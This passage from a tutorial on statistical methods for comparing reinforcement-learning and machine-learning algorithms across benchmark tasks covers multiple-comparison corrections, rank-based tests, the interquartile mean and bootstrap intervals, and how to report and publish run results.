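| 10 on six games, 4 on four, 3 on two | 6 of 12 | 1.00 |

Every row has 82 wins and the same pooled p-value. The first row would be strong evidence of a general improvement, but the last would suggest that the method helps on some games and hurts on others.

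To support a claim about games in general, the researchers could average the ten seeds on each game and run either test on the 12 differences. The sign test would then require at least ten wins, and the Wilcoxon test would require the smaller of the two rank sums to be 13 or less. In the study's game-by-game comparison with a standard store ten times as large, the new method did better on six games, slightly worse on five and tied on one. A sign test on the 11 untied games gives a p-value of 1. This is consistent with the study's claim that the compressed store matches the large one, but a test on so few games could easily miss a sizeable difference.

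## Testing many tasks or many algorithms at once

Someone with a results table for 20 tasks will often run Welch's test on each task and then look for significant results. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but 20 tests give 20 chances of a false positive. Tests considered together are called a family, and the probability of at least one false positive among them is the family-wise error rate.

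If there is no true difference on any task and the m tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level (the family-wise error rate) is 1 − 0.95^m. This is about 40% for ten tests and 64% for 20.

Tests on different tasks are roughly independent because each task has its own runs. When tests share runs, one algorithm's lucky runs can produce several false positives at once. This can happen when a paper compares seven algorithms through all 21 possible t-tests, a practice Demšar criticizes.

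### Holm's correction

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. The largest keeps its value.
3. If a product is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap the results at 1.

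The previous section compared SaDE with eight rivals on 25 functions, using a Wilcoxon test for each. The table applies Holm's correction to those p-values. (For the last two, Derrac and colleagues give only "above 0.2", so the values here come from their rank sums.)

| SaDE against | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHC | 0.00038 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
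| PSO | 0.00673 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| SSGA | 0.00737 | 6 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| SS-Arit | 0.0296 | 5 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| IPOP-CMA-ES | 0.0393 | 4 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| SS-BLX | 0.0626 | 3 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| DE-Exp | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| DE-Bin | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Five of the original p-values are below 0.05, but only three remain below it after adjustment. A Bonferroni correction would leave only CHC below 0.05, since the second-smallest p-value, 0.00673, becomes 0.054 when multiplied by 8.

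Holm's correction works even when the tests share runs, as all eight do here. Suppose the null hypothesis is true for five of the eight comparisons. At most three comparisons can come before the first of these five in the sorted list, so its multiplier is at least five. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those five p-values to be below 0.05/5, or 0.01. The chance of that is at most 5 × 0.01, or 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

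### Thirty Welch's tests in one paper

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, used Holm's correction with Welch's test. In their method, R2PO, a language model proposes the parameters of a simple controller, then revises them based on how the controller behaved. They trained each method ten times on each of ten tasks and compared R2PO with two earlier language-model methods, ProPS and ProPS+, and with the best standard RL algorithm on each task. They corrected the p-values separately for each of these three baselines, giving three families of ten tests.

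They ran these 30 tests on two scores, the mean reward over all of training and the best reward reached at any point. The last column of the table shows the correction recalculated from their published p-values, treating all 30 tests as one family.

| Score | Significant before correction | Holm within each baseline | Holm across all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Best reward | 16 | 10 | 9 |

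The mean-reward results don't depend on how the tests are grouped. For best reward, R2PO's advantage over ProPS on the Swimmer task has an unadjusted p-value of 0.0043, which rises to 0.03 when adjusted for a family of ten tests and to 0.09 for a family of 30. With three separate families, the chance of at least one false positive among the 30 tests can be as high as 15%.

### What belongs in a family

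*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, defines a family as a set of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". So if a paper highlights whichever tasks gave significant results, the family should include every task tested. A reader who cared only about Swimmer before seeing the table can use its unadjusted p-value.

Researchers should choose the families of tests before they see the results, because otherwise they could split a large family until a favourite result becomes significant. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), on RL for language-model agents, fixes its families in a registered analysis for this reason.

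*RLHarness* (2026), which trains models on long multimodal reasoning tasks, uses a larger family of tests than R2PO. It puts six comparisons on each of four data sets into one family of 24 and keeps four exploratory comparisons in another. All 24 results are significant, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.011. The paper also requires each 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. This requirement is redundant if the interval comes from the same t-test, because Holm's correction only raises p-values, so any result that is significant after the correction was already significant before it.

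### Counting only significant wins

Some researchers test every task and then count only the significant wins and losses. They usually argue that some wins are due to luck and shouldn't count. Demšar found this practice in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, each year from 1999 to 2003.

Demšar replies with an imaginary comparison on 1,000 data sets. Algorithm A beats algorithm B on every one, but never significantly, so counting only significant wins would give 1,000 ties. Luck could explain any single win, but if the algorithms were equally good, the chance of one winning all 1,000 would be less than 1 in 10^300.

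The loss of information is also serious in ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a new algorithm is truly better by one SD on each of 20 tasks, with five runs per algorithm. On average, it will have the higher mean on about 19 tasks, but the difference will be significant on only about six. A sign test on 19 wins out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.00004. If the analyst instead counts the other 14 tasks as ties and splits them evenly, the result is 13 wins out of 20, with a p-value of 0.26.

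Six significant wins and no losses would still be strong evidence of some difference, because chance alone produces a significant win on only 2.5% of tasks. The lack of a significant result on the other 14 tasks is not evidence that the algorithms are equal.

When R2PO and ProPS+ are compared on best reward across ten tasks, R2PO has only one significant win after Holm's correction. But its published mean is better on eight tasks and tied on the other two. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.008 without the ties and 0.021 with the ties split evenly. These p-values are somewhat too small because some of the tasks are closely related, with two versions of Mountain Car and three pole-balancing problems. Even so, the evidence that R2PO finds better controllers across these tasks is much stronger than one significant win suggests.

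### The CLRS benchmark's rule

A count of wins can also use a cutoff that involves no test. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, trained five kinds of neural network to imitate 30 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths. By their rule, one network outperforms another on a task if

mean − SD of the first > mean of the second.

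A network wins a task if it outperforms all the others, loses if any other network outperforms it, and otherwise ties. Veličković and colleagues chose to count wins, ties and losses because these counts are less sensitive to outliers than an average over tasks.

The rule checks whether the leader's advantage is larger than the leader's own SD. Like the one-SD rule for bold type, it does not test whether the difference could be due to chance. If two equally good algorithms had normal scores and the same SD, one would still count as better under this rule about 35% of the time with three runs each, and about 5% of the time with ten.

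The following table compares the rule with Welch's test on four of the tasks. It assumes three runs per network, the number of seeds in the study's validation results. MPNN, GAT and PGN are types of graph neural network.

| Task | Leader | Runner-up | CLRS verdict for the leader | Welch p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | PGN, 92.99 ± 0.34 | MPNN, 92.01 ± 0.28 | win | 0.02 |
| Longest common subsequence | GAT, 57.88 ± 1.02 | PGN, 56.82 ± 0.21 | win | 0.21 |
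| Naïve string matching | MPNN, 3.92 ± 0.30 | GAT, 3.01 ± 1.20 | win | 0.32 |
| Prim's algorithm | MPNN, 69.08 ± 7.56 | PGN, 63.33 ± 0.98 | tie | 0.32 |

The last two rows have the same p-value but different verdicts, because the rule uses only the leader's SD. Of the 21 wins in the full results, 13 are significant against the runner-up before any correction for multiple tests.

### Average ranks and the Friedman test

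A researcher comparing several algorithms can first use the Friedman test to check whether they differ at all. On each task, the best algorithm gets rank 1, the next gets 2, and so on, with tied algorithms sharing the average of their ranks. If the algorithms are equally good, their average ranks across tasks should be similar.

Demšar extends the earlier comparison of C4.5 decision trees to four versions on the same 14 data sets. One version uses fixed settings, one tunes the minimum leaf size, one tunes a confidence setting, and one tunes both.

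| Version of C4.5 | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 3.143 |
| Tuned leaf size | 2.000 |
| Tuned confidence | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 |

For k algorithms with average ranks R₁ to R_k on N tasks, the Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4].

Here it is 8.4 × (26.105 − 25), or 9.28. Because this statistic is too conservative, Demšar recommends a corrected version,

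F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²),

which is 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28), or 3.69. This exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so the four versions are not all equally good. (SciPy's Friedman test gives a χ² of 10.95 on the published scores, because it adjusts for ties and treats two scores rounded to 0.975 as equal.)

The Friedman test doesn't identify which versions differ. That takes a second round of tests, called post-hoc tests. The Nemenyi test compares every pair and requires their average ranks to differ by at least a critical difference,

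CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The value of q rises with the number of algorithms. For four algorithms it is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap in the table is 1.18, so no two algorithms differ significantly, even though the Friedman test found a difference among the four.

### Choosing a post-hoc test

The number of comparisons affects which differences are significant. Comparing four algorithms with one another takes six comparisons, but testing only whether tuning improves on the fixed settings takes three. For those three, the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which applies the Bonferroni correction to average ranks, has a critical difference of 1.17. The version with both settings tuned is significantly better than the fixed one, and the version with tuned leaf size falls just short of significance. With Holm's correction for the same three comparisons, both are significantly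 better. A researcher has to choose the smaller set of comparisons before seeing the ranks.

Derrac and colleagues compare many more post-hoc methods on their nine optimization algorithms. DE-Exp had the best average rank, 3.5, and they tested it against the other eight. The table shows four of these comparisons.

| DE-Exp against | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Finner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 0.000006 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
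| CHC | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| SSGA | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| SS-Arit | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

They describe DE-Exp's advantage over all four as significant under every method except Bonferroni. This is true at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.05 Holm's correction confirms only the first two. Finner's method, which they recommend as an alternative to Holm's, confirms all four. Both methods work through the sorted p-values, but Finner's relaxes the threshold faster. Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which Holm's does not.

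A family of eight comparisons is also too small, because DE-Exp was chosen for coming first and any of the nine algorithms could have come first. Applying Holm's correction to all 36 pairs is safer, and it again confirms DE-Exp's advantage over only PSO and CHC.

For comparisons of all pairs, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, proposed more powerful methods than Demšar's. Some of these use the logical links between hypotheses. For instance, if algorithms A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. So once a test has rejected the null hypothesis that A and B are equal, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true, and there is no need to correct for both. Shaffer's method uses this fact to reduce Holm's multipliers. The Bergmann–Hommel method uses it more fully but needs much more computation. On the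 36 pairs, the Nemenyi test and Holm's correction each give four significant differences at the 0.05 level, Shaffer's method gives five and Bergmann–Hommel six. Derrac and colleagues advise against the Nemenyi test and encourage using Shaffer's method.

Derrac and colleagues also describe the Quade test, which is like the Friedman test but gives more weight to tasks where the algorithms' scores differ more. With this test, none of DE-Exp's advantages is significant after correction. They interpret the heavily weighted tasks as the harder ones, but the weights also depend on the units of the score, so the test is unsuitable for raw Atari scores.

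### How other algorithms change the verdict

The more serious objection to average ranks is that the conclusion about two algorithms depends on which others are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrates this with invented accuracies on 20 data sets.

| Algorithm | Data sets 1–10 | Data sets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
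| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

A and B each win ten times by the same margin, so a sign test, a Wilcoxon test and a t-test all give a p-value of 1. But when B wins, the other three algorithms fall between B and A, so A is four ranks behind. When A wins, none do, so B is only one rank behind. Their average ranks therefore differ by 1.5. The critical difference for five algorithms is 1.40 after a Bonferroni correction, so B is significantly better than A under the rank test.

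This could easily happen in an RL paper, because researchers often include weakened versions of their own method. Suppose a new method and a rival each win ten of 20 tasks, and the table also includes three weakened versions of the new method that always rank directly behind it. When the new method wins, the rival comes fifth, behind the weakened versions. When the rival wins, the new method comes second. The new method's average rank is 1.5 and the rival's is 3.0, a difference that counts as statistically significant even though each method beat the other on ten tasks.

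Including other algorithms in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, B was truly better than A by 1.5 SDs on 20 data sets, and three much stronger algorithms always took the top three places. A sign test between A and B had 94% power, while the rank test had less than 5%. The rank test's standard error grows with the number of algorithms, but the strong algorithms don't change the rank gap between A and B.

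The problem also appears with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a variant called hidden naive Bayes on 54 data sets. They tested the pair alongside every choice of two from five other classifiers. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten groups, although each method's scores were the same in all ten.

### Pairwise tests with a correction

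Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the rank-based post-hoc test with a sign or Wilcoxon test on each pair, followed by a correction such as Holm's. The Wilcoxon p-value for naive Bayes against hidden naive Bayes is 0.0002, whichever other algorithms are in the table.

On Demšar's four versions of C4.5, this gives much the same answer as the rank tests. When all six pairs are compared, the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.051, so no difference is significant at the 0.05 level. When only the three comparisons against the fixed settings are made, the version with tuned leaf size and the version with both settings tuned have adjusted p-values of about 0.03. The number of comparisons matters more in this example than the choice between rank tests and Wilcoxon tests.

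The correction makes a pair's result depend partly on the other algorithms again. Suppose one of three pairs has a p-value of 0.02. If the other two p-values are 0.3 and 0.4, Holm's method multiplies the 0.02 by three and gets 0.06. If they are 0.001 and 0.002, the first pair's p-value stays at 0.02. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case among time-series classifiers on 108 data sets, where replacing one weak classifier with another made the difference between two stronger ones significant. The paper proposes a matrix of pairwise results in which other algorithms cannot affect a pair's entry.

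This dependence is less troubling than the one in average ranks, because each pair's unadjusted p-value never changes. If a paper also reports the unadjusted values, readers can apply the correction that fits their question. Readers can also calculate these values themselves from a table of means that includes every task.

A Wilcoxon test between two algorithms can still depend on the others if the scores are rescaled using all of them. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 27 methods for tabular data on 142 data sets, ran a Friedman test and then Wilcoxon tests on all 351 pairs, of which 260 differed significantly after correction. The tests used errors rescaled on each data set so that the best of the 27 methods scored 0 and the worst scored 1. A method that fails badly on one data set therefore shrinks the differences between the others on that data set, which can change the ranks in their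 Wilcoxon tests. RL papers that rescale returns between the worst and best algorithm in the table have the same problem. Rescaling with fixed reference scores, such as the random and human scores for Atari games, avoids it.

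## Choosing a test for the numbers available and stating the result

Testing each task separately and testing across tasks can give opposite answers from the same table, and both can be right because the tests support different claims. A reader therefore has to decide which claim matters, then check whether the published numbers are enough to test it.

### Two tables on which the tests disagree

In two invented tables, algorithms A and B have five runs each on ten tasks, with equal SDs. In the first table, A leads by 0.6 SDs on every task. In the second, A leads by 5 SDs on one task and 0.2 SDs on three others, and trails by 0.2 SDs on the other six.

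| Two-sided p-value | A leads by 0.6 SDs on all ten tasks | A wins four of ten, one of them hugely |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's test on each task | 0.37 on every task | 0.00005 on one task, 0.76 on the other nine |
| Sign test across tasks | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| Wilcoxon test across tasks | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| t-test on the average gap | 0.004 | 0.03 |

In the first table, each lead is smaller than its standard error of 0.63 SDs, so any one of them could easily be luck, but it is much less likely that all ten are. In the second table, the 5-SD lead would remain significant after Holm's correction for ten tests, but the sign test counts it as one win, the same as a lead of 0.2 SDs.

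The last row averages the ten gaps, measured in SDs. The average has a standard error of 0.63/√10, or 0.2, so t is 3.0 in the first table and 2.2 in the second. The second result depends on one task, without which B would be slightly ahead on average.

Real results would be less tidy than the first table. If A's true lead were 0.6 SDs on every task, A would, on average, have the higher mean on about eight of the ten tasks. Welch's test on a single task would have about 13% power, the sign test 47% and the test on the average gap 84%.

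Patterson and colleagues show the same effect with real agents. They compared five algorithms on a group of tasks, with ten runs per task. On single tasks, the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the algorithms were hard to rank. Combining all 60 runs of each algorithm made the intervals much narrower and the ranking clearer.

### The claim each test supports

A significant Welch's test supports the claim that A has a higher mean on this task and that new runs would probably show it again. A significant sign test supports the claim that A wins more often than B on tasks like these, provided the ten tasks are a reasonable sample of some wider group. If they are not, the sign test shows only that the algorithms differ on at least one of the ten. The test on the average gap supports a claim only about the average over these ten tasks.

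*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction between two questions. Researchers usually test whether a new algorithm beats others on tasks A, B and C. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem would rather know which ones do well across many tasks with little tuning. A table of tuned results on three tasks is weak evidence on the second question, whichever statistical test the reader applies.

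Researchers have to choose the claim they are testing before they compute the p-values. Otherwise, someone could run all four tests on the second table, report only Welch's test on the best task or only the average, and write "A outperforms B" about an algorithm that lost on six of the ten tasks.

### Objections to counting wins

A sign test gives the same p-value whether A beats B by 1% or by 100% on every task. Demšar sees some merit in this, because an average lets an excellent result on one problem make up for poor results elsewhere, while most people want a method that does well on as many problems as possible. That argument is reasonable for someone who doesn't yet know which problem they will face, but less convincing for someone whose own problem resembles the task with the 5-SD lead.

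Readers can estimate the size of a typical lead from the same means. With ten tasks, the range from the second smallest to the second largest difference is a 98% confidence interval for the median difference over tasks of that kind. This interval comes from inverting the sign test, so it needs no SDs and doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. For the two versions of C4.5 on 14 data sets, the median gain in AUC was 0.008, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.033 (the third smallest to the third largest difference).

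The choice of tasks is a more serious problem, since benchmarks are rarely a fair sample. Patterson and colleagues think explanations of why algorithms behave differently carry over to new problems better than rankings do. They cite a study of exploration in Atari. Researchers had concentrated on games where rewards are hard to find, and so had missed that methods with simple random exploration did better across the whole suite than methods that reward visits to rare states. Either a sign test or an average over the hard games alone could have favoured the wrong methods, which is a reason to name the benchmark in the claim whichever test is used.

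Related tasks are easier to deal with, because a reader can average them into a single task. Jordan and colleagues used 15 tasks, including four variations of one pinball game. If four of the ten tasks in the first invented table were variants of one game, averaging them would leave seven tasks. Seven wins out of seven would give a p-value of 0.016, instead of 0.002 for ten out of ten.

With five tasks or fewer, neither the sign test nor the Wilcoxon test can reach significance, so the average gap and its standard error are more useful, as long as the claim is limited to those tasks. With many tasks, the choice of test matters less. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of time-series classification data sets, attributes many of the problems with t-tests in machine learning to samples of 20 data sets or fewer and considers them minor above 30. It still recommends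 the Wilcoxon test "to satisfy reviewers".

Demšar later turned against significance tests of every kind. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, points out that a p-value mixes the size of a difference with the amount of data. In its comparison of two classifiers on hepatitis records, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 test results and 0.048 with 100, although the classifiers differed by less than one percentage point throughout. The paper recommends Bayesian methods, including a Bayesian signed-rank test, which give the probability that one method is better by more than a chosen margin, such as 1%. This probability is more useful than a p-value, but it does not correct for a biased choice of tasks.

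### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues would replace the tests with estimates and intervals for a whole benchmark. They prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all the rescaled run scores. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 12, the mean is 1.9, mostly because of the 12, while the IQM is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4, or 0.5.

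Such outliers are common in Atari. On the game James Bond, two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level, which alone adds about 0.9 to each algorithm's average over 55 games. The median avoids this, but it ignores most of the data. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

To get an interval for the IQM, they use a stratified bootstrap:

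1. On each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the IQM of all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 50,000 repetitions) and take the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two algorithms, resample both and record the difference in IQM each time.

Pooling tasks makes the bootstrap usable with few runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked it against 200 runs per game of one algorithm, DER. Intervals for a whole benchmark were about right with five to ten runs per game. Intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games they were still too narrow at 30. The researchers also raised one algorithm's scores artificially to see how many runs it took to detect the change reliably. Using the median, it took 25 runs per game for a 25% rise and 100 for a 10% rise. Using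 the IQM, it took far fewer for both.

The runs that the IQM drops may be the important ones. Patterson and colleagues found rare, catastrophic failures of the algorithm DQN on nearly every task they tried. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew away and never returned. Algorithm A from the earlier examples, which collapses in a fifth of its runs, has the same mean as the steady algorithm D, but on that task its IQM would be about 100 points higher. Patterson and colleagues think the IQM makes most sense across a collection of tasks, where it limits the influence of games that are trivial or nearly impossible.

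Resampling runs treats the tasks as fixed, so the interval supports a claim only about this benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, since they had only one or two runs per game for two of the algorithms. The intervals became much wider because they now included uncertainty about how the algorithms would do on a different set of games. A reader who has only the means can also resample games by resampling the rows of the table.

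### Probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. The estimate for each task comes from comparing every run of the first algorithm with every run of the second. It is the fraction of these comparisons that the first algorithm wins, with a tie counted as half a win. The overall figure is the average of these estimates over tasks.

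The exact calculation needs the run scores. If the scores are roughly normal, a reader can approximate the probability for one task from the summary as

Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the standard normal probability, as before. For the two DDPG versions compared by Colas and colleagues, this is Φ(1633/1815), or about 0.82. Using the ends of the 95% interval for the gap, 420 and 2846, gives a rough range of 0.59 to 0.94.

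The formula does not include the number of runs. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they do not make it more extreme, as they do a p-value. The estimate is 0.66 for the first invented table above and 0.53 for the second.

The approximation can fail badly when some runs collapse. In the earlier example of two algorithms that both scored 800 ± 247, A beat C in 20 of 25 pairings and B beat C in 10. The approximation gives 0.40 for both, which is correct for B, but the true figure for A is 0.80.

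On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50% to 70%. A figure of 60% means that a single run of the new algorithm loses to a single run of the old one 40% of the time, not that there is a 40% chance that the new algorithm is no better. With normal scores and equal SDs, 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.36 SDs, which is small but may be real.

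### Weighting the tasks

Jordan and colleagues score each run of an algorithm by its percentile among a second algorithm's runs on the same task. The average percentile is the probability that a run of the first algorithm matches or beats a run of the second, so on a single task it is nearly the same as the probability of improvement.

Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, who give every task equal weight, they set the weights by solving a game between two players. One player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and the other picks a task and a comparison algorithm to keep the score low. This weighting stops an algorithm from benefiting when the benchmark contains many copies of a task that suits it. They also draw each run's hyperparameters at random from preset ranges instead of tuning them, so an algorithm that works only with careful settings does badly.

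One study ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small tasks. Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rates scored 0.46 and 0.44, clearly ahead of the rest. The next best scored 0.16, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.31, and even with 10,000 runs its score was not statistically distinguishable from those of the eight below it. PPO, one of the most widely used RL algorithms, came last with 0.05. With good settings, though, all the algorithms, including PPO, came close to the best possible score.

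Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues designed their methods for three to ten. The gap comes partly from Jordan and colleagues' use of random hyperparameters, which make scores vary much more, and partly from their stricter intervals. In a smaller version of their experiment, repeated 1,000 times, bootstrap intervals failed 11% of the time with ten runs and 7% with 10,000, against a target of at most 5%. Their most cautious intervals never failed, but detected no differences with 1,000 runs. Thousands of runs are practical on tasks that finish in seconds, but almost no one can do that many on Atari.

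The next table shows what a reader can compute from each kind of published result.

| Method | Run scores | Mean, SD and number of runs | Means only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's test on one task | yes | yes | no |
| Seed-paired test | yes, if seeds match | only for an assumed correlation | no |
| Sign or Wilcoxon test across tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| Average gap, with uncertainty from runs | yes | yes | no |
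| Average gap, with uncertainty from tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of improvement | yes | normal approximation | no |
| IQM with a stratified bootstrap | yes | no, without assuming a distribution | no |
| Game-weighted percentiles | yes | no, without assuming a distribution | no |

### If the run scores are available

Run scores are worth looking for before testing a summary. Besides the Open RL Benchmark, a public archive from Agarwal and colleagues has 100 runs per game for each of six algorithms on the 26-game Atari 100k benchmark. It also has individual runs for the full Atari benchmark, Procgen and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated-robot tasks. The original code for DER and another algorithm, OTR, was not available, so some of these runs come from new implementations, and their scores may differ from those in the original papers.

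For one task, Welch's test is suitable after plotting the scores. For a whole benchmark, the stratified bootstrap on the difference between the two algorithms is suitable. Pairing runs by seed is worthwhile only if the experiment actually controlled the randomness. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found very little correlation between the two sets of scores, so pairing their archived runs by seed number would add almost nothing.

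The main check is whether both sets of scores follow the same protocol, especially whether they record the final score or the best score during training. Any failed runs belong in the result:

> On this game, A's 20 runs averaged 12 points more than B's 100 archived runs (95% interval 3 to 21). A's average includes one run that failed to learn.

### If the paper gives means, SDs and run counts

Welch's test suits a claim about one task. It can be computed directly from the published means, standard deviations and numbers of runs, and simulating runs from these figures only adds noise or false precision. If the task stands out from a longer list, Holm's correction should cover the whole list. If the algorithms shared seeds, their results may be correlated, so the analysis should repeat the test for a range of assumed correlations.

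Before trusting the p-value, check that the ± is an SD and that n counts training runs. Then add an imaginary failed run to the winner. The DDPG result does not survive this last check, so the wording should state the assumptions behind it:

> On Half-Cheetah, DDPG scored 1633 points more with parameter noise than with action noise (ten runs each, 95% interval 420 to 2846). We calculated the interval from the published means and SDs, assuming independent and roughly normal scores.

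A non-significant result needs a statement about what the experiment could have detected. For the five-run pilot from the same study, a reader could write:

> The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but with five runs per algorithm the experiment would probably have missed a true gap of 1,000 points.

To test a claim about the whole table, one can use the same numbers in a sign test, a Wilcoxon test or a test on the average gap. The test on the average gap requires scores on a common scale, such as human-normalised scores.

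### If the paper gives only means

Without standard deviations, a reader can test across tasks but not within one. The Wilcoxon test is the better choice if a larger difference means the same thing on every task, and the sign test is safer if it doesn't. For either test, the reader should check how many runs are behind each mean, merge tasks that are variants of each other, and break ties caused by rounding first in favor of one algorithm and then the other. Training length and task version must also be the same for both algorithms.

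For the first invented table, an honest report would be:

> A had the higher published mean on all ten tasks (two-sided sign test, p = 0.002), with a median lead of 4%. The means do not show whether A is reliably better on any particular task.

With five tasks or fewer, the count can be reported without a p-value, as in "A had the higher mean on four of the five tasks".

### If the paper gives only one aggregate

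A single average or median for each algorithm is usually not enough to run a test. Overall success rates on a fixed set of test episodes are an exception, because the totals limit what the paired result can be.

If each aggregate has a confidence interval, a reader can estimate an interval for the difference between two algorithms. Suppose algorithm A has an interquartile mean (IQM) of 0.62 (0.54 to 0.70) and algorithm B has 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58). If the runs are independent and the intervals roughly symmetric, the difference is 0.12 ± √(0.08² + 0.08²), or about 0.01 to 0.23, which excludes zero.

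Both numbers must be the same kind of aggregate, because Agarwal and colleagues found that algorithms on Atari ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean (IQM). The numbers should also come from similar numbers of runs, because a median over games is biased when each game has only a few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the bias with five runs was more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

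The choice of scale can also change which algorithm ranks first. Jordan and colleagues warn against averaging the ratios of an algorithm's scores to those of a reference algorithm, because the ranking can depend on which algorithm is the reference. The following example uses invented scores for two algorithms.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average ratio to X | Average ratio to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
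| Y | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Each algorithm looks 25% better when the other is the reference. If a paper gives only such an average, the most a reader can write is something like this:

> The paper reports a higher average for A (1.25 against 1.00, relative to B). It gives no results by task and no measure of uncertainty, so the difference may be due to chance or to the choice of reference.

### What to publish

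Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run. A plain text file with one row per run is enough:

```
algorithm,task,seed,final_score,best_score,episodes
A,Hopper-v4,0,2914.2,3120.5,100
A,Hopper-v4,1,3067.8,3201.3,100
B,Hopper-v4,0,2755.1,2980.4,100
```

A file with one row per run would have 750 rows for three algorithms run five times on each of 50 games. Readers could use it to run every test in the table of methods above and rescale the scores as they choose. A second file with the return of each evaluation episode would let readers separate the variation between agents from the noise in testing them.

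The file should include runs that crashed or diverged. Patterson and colleagues list dropping such runs, or replacing them with runs on new seeds, among the common errors in RL experiments. The paper should also explain what a shared seed controls. Runs from hyperparameter tuning belong in a separate file. Jordan and colleagues note that researchers already do many of these runs but leave them out of their papers, even though the runs show how an algorithm performs before anyone has found good settings for it.

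If there is room only for a table, each cell needs a mean, an SD and the number of training runs, with enough digits to repeat a t-test. Adding the lowest score to each cell would reveal most collapses. The table should cover every task the researchers tried and use raw scores, with any reference scores listed separately. If the algorithms shared seeds, a column with the SD of the paired differences would let readers run the paired t-test without guessing the correlation.
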